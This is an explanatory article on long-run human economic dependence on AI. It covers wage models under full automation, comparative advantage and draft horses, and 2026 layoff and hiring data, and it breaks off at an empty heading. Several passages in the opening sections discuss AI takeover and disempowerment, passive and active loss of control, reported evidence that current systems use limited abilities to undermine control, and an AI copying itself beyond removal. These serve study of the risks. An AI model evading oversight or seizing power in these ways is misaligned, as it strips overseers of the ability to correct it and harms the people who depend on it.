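# Long-run human economic dependence on AI systems

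## What economic dependence on AI means, and how it differs from losing control

People are economically dependent on AI when their living standard comes from what AI systems produce and they could not replace that output themselves. Most people already depend on strangers in this way for food. City dwellers could not grow a week's meals, but farmers need customers, and city dwellers have jobs that let them pay. If AI systems came to do most or all productive work, people would still need the output, while the systems, or whoever controlled them, might need very little in return. Economists, philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether people could live securely on these terms, partly because they use "economic dependence" to describe several quite different problems.

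### The terms

Capital is everything productive besides human labour. A bakery's capital includes its oven, van, shop and land; AI systems and the chips that run them are capital too. The labour share is the fraction of income paid for work rather than to the owners of capital. If a bakery has $100,000 left after buying flour and power, and pays $60,000 of it in wages, its labour share is 60%. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), calculates this share for American business by dividing pay by the value of output. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share on this measure fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. The news outlet Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross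 domestic income, which stood at 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026.

AI did not cause all of this decline, most of which happened before today's systems existed. In September, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the economist Gregory Daco's view that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. General dependence is also still far off, since about half of American income continues to reach people as pay for work.

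Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, from accounting to electrical work. Full automation means that no essential task in the economy requires a human worker. AGI could exist for years before full automation, because an economy may still require people for work that AI is able to do. For example, a pharmacy might own a machine that fills every prescription correctly but still employ a pharmacist because the law requires a signature. Full automation would not end all human work, since audiences might still pay for inessential work such as a human pianist's performance.

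The remaining terms concern security rather than production. Standing means having votes, property and legal rights that courts and officials actually enforce, whether or not one is economically useful. Someone who has never held a job can still vote, own an inherited house and sue a neighbour who fences off part of the garden. Leverage is the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to harm its interests. For example, a village's only plumber can refuse to come to a flooded kitchen, and the customer can take the plumber to court. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) traces human leverage over AI to the same two sources, namely the AI's dependence on what people supply and people's ability to harm its interests if bargaining fails.

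Goodwill is a stronger party's willingness to treat a weaker one well when nothing compels it to. For example, a cat has no contract or vote, and its owner feeds it out of fondness.

### Poor, unneeded, without influence, unable to correct the AI

Discussions of AI and work often conflate four conditions, any of which can occur without the other three. People may be poor, unneeded (nobody gains by employing them), without influence over the decisions that shape their society, or unable to stop, change or overrule AI systems. The last condition is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible.

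Poverty can exist without AI. A farm labourer in a poor democracy can go hungry even though the landowner needs him to bring in the harvest, his vote counts, and he and his neighbours could switch off any machine in the district.

A lottery winner who stops working is no longer needed as a worker but still has money and a political voice, and the same might be true of a whole population. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, sketches a case in which people lose jobs to automation but keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and use redistribution to support those who lost their work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if AI systems come to produce most of the culture people consume, people's demand will determine what succeeds as long as they have much more money than AI systems do. Both arguments start with people who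 still hold something valuable, either votes or money, but neither shows that they would keep it.

People can live comfortably, and even be needed, without having any influence. A well-paid foreign engineer in an absolute monarchy may have an employer who would struggle without her, but she has no say in how the country is run. Similarly, if a small group owned AI systems that obeyed it perfectly, everyone else might live well but have no influence, even though humans could still correct the systems. It therefore matters which people can correct an AI system, not only whether anyone can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an extreme version, in which humanity stays numerous and prosperous but permanently loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. The paper adds that dependence alone does not amount to this, since people delegate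 decisions all the time and keep ways to revise the arrangement; disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

The least familiar case is one in which people cannot correct an AI system but nothing else has gone wrong. For example, a program might copy itself onto so many computers that nobody can remove it, yet do nothing there except compute digits of pi. People would have lost control of the program, but they would still earn wages, do useful work and vote in elections. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) allows for such cases by defining control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Losing control of an AI system therefore differs from losing control of what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. According to the paper, the second loss can also happen without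 any AI system gaining control of anything, since disruption may be enough.

Economic dependence on AI and loss of control can each occur without the other, but they are related. A government may have full legal authority to shut down the system that runs its hospitals, yet never do so because patients would die. Economic dependence would then have led to something close to loss of control, without any resistance from the system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls this passive loss of control, where people hand over important decisions until those decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. It distinguishes this from active loss of control, where AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both under one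 heading. Gradual disempowerment, the subject of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is a slow loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces people in them, without any AI seizing power.

### Takeover and disempowerment

An AI takeover is more dramatic than economic dependence. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) uses the term for cases where AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. Disempowerment is broader because it can have other causes. A group of people might use AI to seize power from everyone else, or the world might become too complex for people to understand and shape.

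Bales distinguishes two meanings of "power" to show that AI systems could gain it without people losing it. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate, one party holds it at another's expense. Power-to is the capacity to act and achieve things, and one party's gain need not reduce anyone else's. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients can also do more than before. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect them to seek power-to. So AI systems could become immensely productive without people losing anything. Predicting disempowerment requires a further assumption, for instance that the systems will take resources people need or will use their capacities to rule.

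Bales then distinguishes three harms people might suffer. Incapacitation is losing the power to build a flourishing life, including the ability to get food and shelter and form social connections. Disenfranchisement is losing human influence over the shape of civilisation. Domination is being subject to another's illegitimate power. One can occur without another. In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People would then be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

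Domination bears most directly on economic dependence, because philosophers dispute whether merely being able to control people is enough to dominate them. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that it is, so a servant is dominated even if the master never interferes. Bales, following Robert Sparrow, finds a strong case that highly capable AI systems in charge of military and economic systems would dominate people in this sense, even if they never used their power. People who lived well on the output of such systems would then have a complaint, even though nobody had yet harmed them. Bales does not take a side on whether Pettit is right, and goes on to consider whether AI systems would actively exercise control.

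To have a motive for ruling people, AI systems would need to be strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to gain from human labour or fear human resistance. Systems with no use for people have less reason to command them but, as Bales notes, also have one fewer reason to avoid harming them. An AI system might also take the resources people live on without wanting to command anyone. Bales thinks radical disempowerment is most plausible if some systems have very large-scale, long-term goals, but considers the existing arguments for expecting such goals speculative.

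Some advocates of legal freedoms for AI systems argue that disempowerment may be acceptable if it is peaceful. They use "peaceful disempowerment" to mean a decline in humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making authority, without violence or catastrophe and without people losing their legal rights. A future in which AI systems stole people's wealth, subverted the courts or made the climate unlivable would not qualify.

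A falling human share of the economy need not mean hardship. Suppose people own everything in an economy that produces 100 units a year, then AI systems expand production to 10,000 and the human share drops to 5%. People then have 500 units a year, five times what they started with, but only a twentieth of the influence over any decision determined by wealth. In Bales's terms, this is disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Peaceful disempowerment by definition leaves people's rights intact, but it is not at all clear that people with a twentieth of the wealth could keep those rights enforced. Bales raises a separate doubt. If AI systems had moral status, their greater influence might be just once such a society existed, but that would not mean people should welcome the prospect while they can still decide whether to create those systems.

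### Depending on a tool and depending on an agent

A modern city depends on its electricity grid about as thoroughly as anyone could depend on AI. Water pumps, hospitals and shops stop without it, and no household could build a substitute. The grid fails when a storm brings down a line, and engineers can study such failures and keep spare parts. It has no goals, so it never cuts off a district to get something, though its owners and operators could. That is one reason governments regulate utilities. If AI systems were tools of this kind, depending on them economically would mean depending on their owners and operators, and the remedies would be those that already exist for powerful people and companies.

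An agent chooses actions because they promote some goal, so it could act in ways its users don't expect if its goals differed from theirs or its circumstances changed. Spare parts are little protection against that. Much then depends on alignment (the degree to which an AI system's goals include what people want) and on whatever leverage people retain. Some AI systems now in use only produce text for a person to review, while others take actions themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people have fewer chances to intervene before a failure causes harm when systems act themselves. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, there is evidence that today's systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. A population living on the output of such agents would have to consider both the owners' intentions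 and the systems' behaviour.

### Two questions

Can people keep their standing through mass job loss and any unrest it brings? If they can, what determines whether they share power with AI systems or rely on goodwill? Sharing power here means that people and AI systems each hold rights or leverage that the other cannot remove at will.

Four comparisons help with these questions, and each tests something different that dependent people might rely on. Pensioners are a test of whether legal claims hold up after the claimant stops working. Landed aristocrats, a comparison from *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), are a test of whether owning capital preserves influence while new wealth grows elsewhere. Citizens of oil states are a test of whether a government answers to people whose work and taxes it does not need. Draft horses are a test of what happens to workers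 with neither property nor votes when a machine does their job more cheaply. The stronger party was human in all four cases, so they cannot establish how an AI system would behave in that position.

If AI systems have interests, those interests also depend on human goodwill, because the systems have no rights today. They cannot own property, vote or sue, and their developers may retrain them or shut them down. Under shared power, people would give up some of their freedom to alter or delete AI systems. In exchange, they would gain a claim on what the systems produce that did not depend on the systems' good intentions.

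## What happens to wages when AI can do all work

Most people live on wages, and if AGI could do every kind of work, employers would have little reason to pay a worker more than AGI would cost for the same work. In the main economic models of this situation, labour's share of income falls towards zero. That doesn't determine how much a worker's pay can buy, because a wage can hold steady while the economy grows so much that all wages together become a tiny fraction of income.

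### From a product to a sum

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of types of work. People can do every type, and computers can do each one once someone has found out how. If a computer needs c units of compute to match one worker at a given type of work, then L people and Q units of compute together do L + Q/c units of that work.

Restrepo defines AGI as the state in which c, the compute needed to do a piece of work, is finite for all work. Work that no machine can do has an infinite c. He also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit. A finite c can still be very large. For example, an AI therapist as good as the best human one might use so much compute that nobody would run it. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy along with compute.

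Restrepo separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work also grows or its value climbs without limit. Producing energy, feeding people and delivering goods are likely examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its value stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts and possibly academic economics as examples.

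Machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose, for example, that only people made deliveries. The number of drivers would stay roughly fixed while compute grew, so factories would produce more and more goods for the same drivers to carry. The price of a delivery would eventually exceed the cost of having machines drive, because c is finite. The price of supplementary work may never rise that far, so people may keep some of it permanently.

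A toy economy whose only product is delivered meals illustrates the effect on pay. Each meal takes one hour to cook and one hour to deliver, and there are 100 workers with an hour each. Without AI, half of them cook and half deliver, producing 50 meals, or half a meal per worker. If AI can cook but not deliver, and compute is plentiful, all 100 people deliver and output doubles to 100 meals. The drivers earn about one meal each, because they are scarce and compute isn't. Adding more compute doesn't raise output further, because nobody is free to deliver the extra food. Economists often model an economy like this as people multiplied by machines, because each makes the other more valuable.

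Once AI can also deliver meals, one unit of compute can replace an hour of human work at either task, so compute and human hours add together. With 1,000 units of compute and 100 workers, the economy has the equivalent of 1,100 hours of work and makes 550 meals. Without the workers, it would make 500. The workers therefore add 50 meals, and each earns half a meal, the same as before AI existed.

Restrepo proves more generally that once compute can do all bottleneck work, output approaches A × (Q + H), plus a limited contribution from supplementary work that people keep. Q is now the economy's total compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all the workers who compete with machines, and A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. A worker's wage settles at A × c, the value of the compute that would replace them. No employer would pay more, because renting the compute would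 be cheaper, and competition between employers stops them paying less. Someone who can do several kinds of work earns the most from whichever kind would take the most compute to replace. People in supplementary work that firms haven't automated earn somewhat less than their replacement cost, since otherwise firms would automate that work too.

### The labour share and the wage

The labour share is at most H / (Q + H), where Q is the world's compute and H is now the compute needed to replace every worker. If there are 5 billion workers and replacing each takes 10^16 operations a second, H is 5 × 10^25 operations a second. The labour share is then at most one half when the world's compute equals H, and at most about 0.5% when it reaches 10^28 operations a second.

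Wages, measured in goods, are the same at both points. If 10^16 operations a second can produce $30,000 worth of goods a year, each worker earns $30,000 a year, and all workers together earn $150 trillion. Compute also produces $150 trillion at the first point, but it produces $30,000 trillion at the second, where the workers' unchanged $150 trillion is only about 0.5% of total output. Both points are far beyond the world's computing capacity, which Restrepo, citing a 2023 estimate, puts at about 10^21 operations a second.

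The amount of compute needed to replace a worker in this example is an assumption. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, but those are guesses about brains, and an AI system might need far more or far less to do a particular job. At 10^18 operations a second per worker, the labour share could still be as high as a third when total compute reached 10^28 operations a second.

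The wage depends less on c than the share does. If better algorithms halved c for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so the wage, A × c, would not change. A worker's wage falls if c drops faster for their own work than for work in general, and rises if general technological progress raises A by more than c falls. When Restrepo also lets compute do scientific research, discoveries keep raising A, which implies that wages grow too, though more slowly than the economy.

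### Whether total wages can fall

Restrepo argues that AGI cannot push total wages below their level before AGI. If it did, people could set up a zone without AGI and produce things the old way. His proof assumes competitive markets, in which no rearrangement of production would increase output. Moving a small, representative group of workers into the zone would add their old wages to output and subtract their new ones. Since the move cannot increase output, the new wages must be at least as high as the old.

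The guarantee compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute. In the toy economy, each worker earned half a meal before AI, and the guarantee holds exactly. It does not protect the full meal that drivers earned when AI could cook but not deliver. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find the same pattern in a model with ordinary capital as well as AI. Wages are the same when machines can do everything as when they can do nothing, and are higher for much of the range in between. Today's workers are in that range, with many machines to help them. If they moved to a zone without AGI, they would need ovens and vans, and would have to pay as much for them as AI companies were willing to pay for the same capital.

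The zone would also need land, energy and materials, and the proof fails in that case, as Restrepo acknowledges. Suppose output is the square root of workers times fields, and 100 people work 100 fields. They produce 100 units, which the workers and landowners split equally under competition, so each worker earns 0.5. If companies then add 9,900 AI workers that farm exactly as well as people, output rises to 1,000. The landowners receive 500 and the 10,000 workers split the other 500, so a person's wage falls to 0.05. Starting a zone would not help, because the rent on a field would have risen from 0.5 to 5.

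Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, which would limit the damage, and that even if it didn't, wages and rents combined would still rise. In the example they rise from 100 to 505. Landowners gain, but someone who owns only their labour loses nine tenths of their income.

Scarce resources also worsen the outlook for wages before full automation. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, so automation is never complete. Wages rise forever in this economy unless it depends on a resource in fixed supply. If such a resource accounts for a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years, and after about 25 years a worker is worth no more than a unit of capital.

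Wages might fall below the cost of staying alive. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, January 2025), Matthew Barnett puts the chance of this at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. In the short run, he argues, companies may be able to add AI workers much faster than they can build the factories and railways those workers would use, which would make labour of every kind abundant and cheap. Faster innovation could outweigh this for many years, but it must eventually slow down. Even 1% annual productivity growth, continued for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, land and energy would limit growth.

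Before the Industrial Revolution, scarce farmland kept wages near subsistence. When wages fell too low, people died of hunger, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AI systems don't need food, and if they do the same work using less energy than a person needs, companies can keep adding them even after human wages have fallen below the price of food.

Barnett calls his percentages guesses, and he did not derive them from a fitted model. The argument that wages will eventually fall is more convincing than the dates, since it requires only that resources are scarce, rapid innovation ends and AI workers cost less to run than people. But it covers only wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, an essay on their company's blog, expect most people to become much better off as wages collapse, because they will have income from other sources. Whether most people would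 have that income depends on who owns the compute and the land.

### Comparative advantage and the draft horse

Many economists doubt that machines could ever make people unemployable, because people would always have a comparative advantage in something. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), applies this argument to AI that is better than people at everything.

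In Smith's example, a fixed amount of compute could run an AI doctor for an hour and produce $1,000 of value, while a human doctor would produce only $200. But the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it for medicine would waste $1,000. The AI therefore does the engineering while the human doctor sees the patient. Smith adds that more plentiful AI would not change this, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for compute.

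The example explains why someone would hire the doctor, but her pay depends on the value of compute. In an hour she does a fifth of what the AI doctor would do, so she saves a fifth of the compute it would use. That saving is worth $400 if an hour of the AI doctor's compute could earn $2,000 in engineering. If companies build so many chips that the best remaining use earns $500, her hour is worth $100. Smith expects the value of compute to rise without limit. In Restrepo's model, spending grows but so does the compute competing for it, and the value of each unit settles at A. That value keeps rising only if technology keeps improving, so Barnett's point about the limits of innovation applies here too. Restrepo also notes that, in trade theory, both sides need not specialise. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price, and AI has that role here.

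Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a particular number of jobs. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep an advantage in only a few remaining tasks, at a fraction of their present wages.

Draft horses also had a comparative advantage. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives an example in which, in a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. A farmer who owns both should therefore use both, unless keeping the horse costs more than those 10 ton-miles earn.

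The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a passage reproduced in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that there was always a wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it no longer covered their feed. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, and that fewer than 3 million draft animals remained by 1960. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924.

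Feed may not have been the main problem, however. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors reduced the demand for it. The land used to grow feed for American horses and mules fell from about 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. A commenter on *Learning more from horse employment history*, apparently its author, suggests that shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's own time mattered more, since tractors did not make those cheaper. The commenter concedes that this weakens the comparison with people, because AGI could reduce the cost of nearly everything people need.

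The replacement of horses by tractors shows that a worker with a comparative advantage can still cost more than it earns. It is poor evidence that machines will make land unaffordable for workers, because tractors freed land that horses had been using, while data centres and power stations would take up land.

Smith now treats resources as the central question. In the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he writes that comparative advantage protects wages only if something limits AI but not people. A shortage of chips meets this condition, but a shortage of energy does not, because people need energy too, and the owners of AI might bid its price so high that others could not afford fuel or food. Smith therefore favours some legal restriction on the land and energy that data centres can use. This brings his view much closer to Barnett's, and their remaining disagreement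 is largely about whether governments would act, though Smith thinks most would.

### Gradual and jagged transitions

How the economy reaches full automation could matter to someone working today at least as much as what happens afterward. In one of the two extremes Restrepo compares, compute is the limit. AI can already do a task, but firms have better uses for their chips, so they automate it only once human wages for the task have risen to the cost of the compute. Workers then leave the task gradually. Total wages rise throughout, and an individual's pay dips only while machines are taking over one of their tasks.

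If compute is plentiful and algorithms are what limit automation, firms automate a task as soon as someone finds a method that works. Consider an interpreter who translates documents and also works in court. When AI learns to translate documents, she can move entirely to court work, and her pay may go up or down. When AI learns to interpret in court, she has no other work to move to, and her wage drops at once to the value of the compute that would replace her. Before then, she earned a premium for doing needed work that no machine could do. Other workers may still earn such premiums, so inequality could rise sharply even if average pay did not fall.

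Korinek and Suh's simulations have both smooth and abrupt paths. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine would need to do them, and let the frontier of what machines can do advance steadily. Wages then depend on a race. Automation pushes displaced workers into fewer and fewer tasks, which lowers their pay, while investment gives the remaining workers more capital to work with, which raises it. The researchers ran four scenarios:

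| Scenario | Spread of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year, without end | Rise at nearly the same pace as output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

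A collapse here means wages fall to what a unit of capital earns, which is also what they would have been without automation. In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse before machines can do everything. In one illustration, with ten times as much capital as labour, total wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% once machines can do more than 83%. People in the last human jobs might therefore see their pay rise for years and take that as evidence that automation was good for them.

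In the nearer term, AI may hold down some workers' wages and raise others' without lowering average pay. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which American output is 32% higher by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower and other wages grow faster. Both groups could still earn more than they do today.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, derive a condition for total labour income to fall to zero as automation approaches completion. Labour income falls as the share of tasks that still need people shrinks, but this is offset by the extra productivity AI gives people in those tasks and by the effect of growth in other inputs. Labour income tends to zero if and only if the shrinkage, added up over time, exceeds the two offsets by an amount that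 grows without limit. For instance, if the human share of tasks shrinks by 10% a year while the offsets contribute 4% and 3%, labour income falls by about 3% a year and tends to zero, but if the offsets contribute 6% and 5%, it grows.

Adding more AI workers reduces labour income when they are close substitutes for people and raises it when they are poor substitutes. Average pay can be misleading because the income from each remaining human job may rise while the number of those jobs falls towards zero.

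This outcome is harsher than Restrepo's constant wage because Edhan and Hellman assume that people have no productive role in tasks AI has taken over. In the other two models, people can keep doing those tasks alongside machines and earn whatever their work saves in compute or capital. A displaced driver, for example, could always deliver a few more meals. The assumption that people can keep contributing seems right if employers can add a person to an automated process at little cost, but wrong if that person would mostly disrupt it.

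### Work that people might keep

All of these results assume that AI will be able, or nearly able, to do every kind of work. One reason to doubt this is that jobs also include tasks AI does less well. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of radiologists. Algorithms now read chest X-rays better than they do, but radiologists also talk to patients, coordinate with other clinicians and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. Edhan and Hellman's treatment of jobs shows how much this can matter. Suppose a job needs a person as long as any one of its ten core tasks does, and each task is automated independently of the others. When machines can do 90% of all tasks, about 65% of such jobs still need a person, but at 99% just under 10% do, so bundling tasks delays job losses, which then happen quickly.

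Optimists about wages usually expect new kinds of work to appear. Digital marketing jobs didn't exist in 1950, for example, and over two centuries of mechanisation people have found new work faster than machines have replaced the old. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old abilities, so machines that have all those abilities can do a new job as soon as it appears. Writing prompts for an AI system, for instance, consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek argues that technology created jobs in the past because people were the bottleneck, and that no economic law requires it to create them.

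Horses also got new jobs when machines took over their old ones. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years, but trains needed horses to carry goods to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. New work for horses kept appearing until engines could do that work too. The history of human employment so far fits the optimists' account, but it would look the same if AGI were about to end human employment.

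*What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, suggests that the "relational sector", work that people value because another person does it, might stay scarce. Restrepo thinks enough compute can usually make up for a missing human touch. He suggests that few parents would refuse a sick child a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for a wedding singer or a close friend. If buyers will accept only a human, c is infinite and Restrepo's ceiling on wages disappears.

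Even modest demand for human service could support high wages. If the economy were a hundred times its present size and people spent 2% of their income on human service, workers would earn twice today's total output. The labour share would then stop at 2% instead of falling to zero. But customers would need money, and most could not earn it by selling services to one another unless the owners of AI were also buying. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that nothing guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one. Horse numbers in the United States partly recovered as people kept horses for companionship and entertainment, but the 5.3 million there in 1999 were a fifth of the number once on its farms.

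The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the usual prediction of rapid automation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise production around it. After a new AI method is invented, they argue, companies must still build products and change how their staff work, and they do this slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of directing and checking AI systems.

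Slow adoption would allow more time for new capital to raise wages, and on Korinek and Suh's figures that could determine whether wages rise or collapse. The eventual effect on wages would be the same, however, if machines came to do everything. Supervision is more durable than other work, because people may reserve it for humans even when AI could do it better, as they may with the work of judges and lawmakers. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing after full automation became possible. They also calculate how much output would be lost by deliberately slowing automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible. The loss is small at first but eventually reaches almost all the output the economy could have had.

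## How many jobs AI has displaced so far, and what forecasters expect

AI has not yet caused mass job loss in the United States. Employers are laying off few people by historical standards, and unemployment stands at 4%. The clearest change is that young people are finding fewer openings in occupations where AI can do much of the work, though researchers disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

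### Four things to count

A claim about AI and jobs may concern the tasks AI can do, the workers employers lay off, the people they don't hire, or the number of people unemployed. For example, an insurer with 100 claims clerks might find that AI can do 60% of their tasks and stop replacing the ten clerks who leave each year. After three years it would have laid off no one but would have 30 fewer clerks. The official unemployment rate would rise only if the people who would have taken those jobs were still looking for work. Some will have found other jobs, and the rate leaves out those who stayed in education or stopped looking.

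What AI can do is a poor guide to how many jobs it has displaced. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which the AI systems of 2025 already matched or outperformed up to 47% of industry professionals. Far fewer than 47% of professionals lost their jobs. Even in software development, where AI has changed daily work more than in most fields, developers' share of American employment rose over the past year, according to labour economist Guy Berger's *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026).

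The number of jobs and the unemployment rate can also fall at the same time. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in a month when analysts had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell. The two figures come from separate surveys, and unemployment can fall without anyone finding work if enough people stop looking.

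### Layoffs

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. It counted 75,321 cuts in November, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers attributed 28% of these to AI and a third to market or economic conditions (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). They attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November, 160% more than a year earlier, and 214,218 since Challenger began tracking AI as a reason in 2023 (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

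These numbers are small beside ordinary turnover. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September. Eleven months of cuts attributed to AI come to less than a tenth of that number. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record.

The Challenger count is also a weak measure of what AI has done. It covers planned cuts, some of which will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The AI figure for November was more than 16 times October's, which probably reflects the timing of a few large companies' announcements more than the pace of automation. Employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen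 thinks many do, because, he says, AI was not good enough to do the jobs in question until December 2025.

The 41% fall in total announced job cuts from last year is also weak evidence that AI is harmless. More than half of the decline comes from government, where announced cuts fell by 92% after an exceptional 2025. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than in the same months of last year.

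### Jobs that never open

Brynjolfsson and colleagues track employment using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Matty Smith, 2026) presents their August update. Researchers call an occupation "exposed" if AI can do a large part of its tasks or if people already use AI for them. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations is about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, compared with 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

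The 19% gap measures how far young workers' employment in more exposed occupations fell behind their employment in less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and grew to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap would put the more exposed ones at about 89. Most of the change comes from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to replace tasks than to assist with them.

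*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reaches a similar conclusion about hiring using different data. It finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are not leaving or losing their jobs any faster than before, but once unemployed, they take longer to find another.

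Slower job finding can raise unemployment even if layoffs don't increase. If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and a quarter of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at about 3.8%, where as many people enter unemployment as leave it. If only a fifth of the unemployed find work each month, it settles at about 4.8%. People also stay unemployed for longer. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that, in most age and education groups, the share of the unemployed who have been searching for at least six months is higher than before the pandemic.

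Other people are never counted as unemployed. In a Dallas Fed study, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) trace most of the fall in young people's employment in these occupations to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, as a student does on graduating. They find that the most exposed occupations' share of young workers' employment fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Workers aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force, so even if everyone affected by this decline had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

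A much larger estimate comes from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the two groups extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment and compared it with what happened. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend implies. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Attributing the whole shortfall to AI assumes that nothing else has slowed white-collar hiring since 2019, but the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

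### Why the studies disagree

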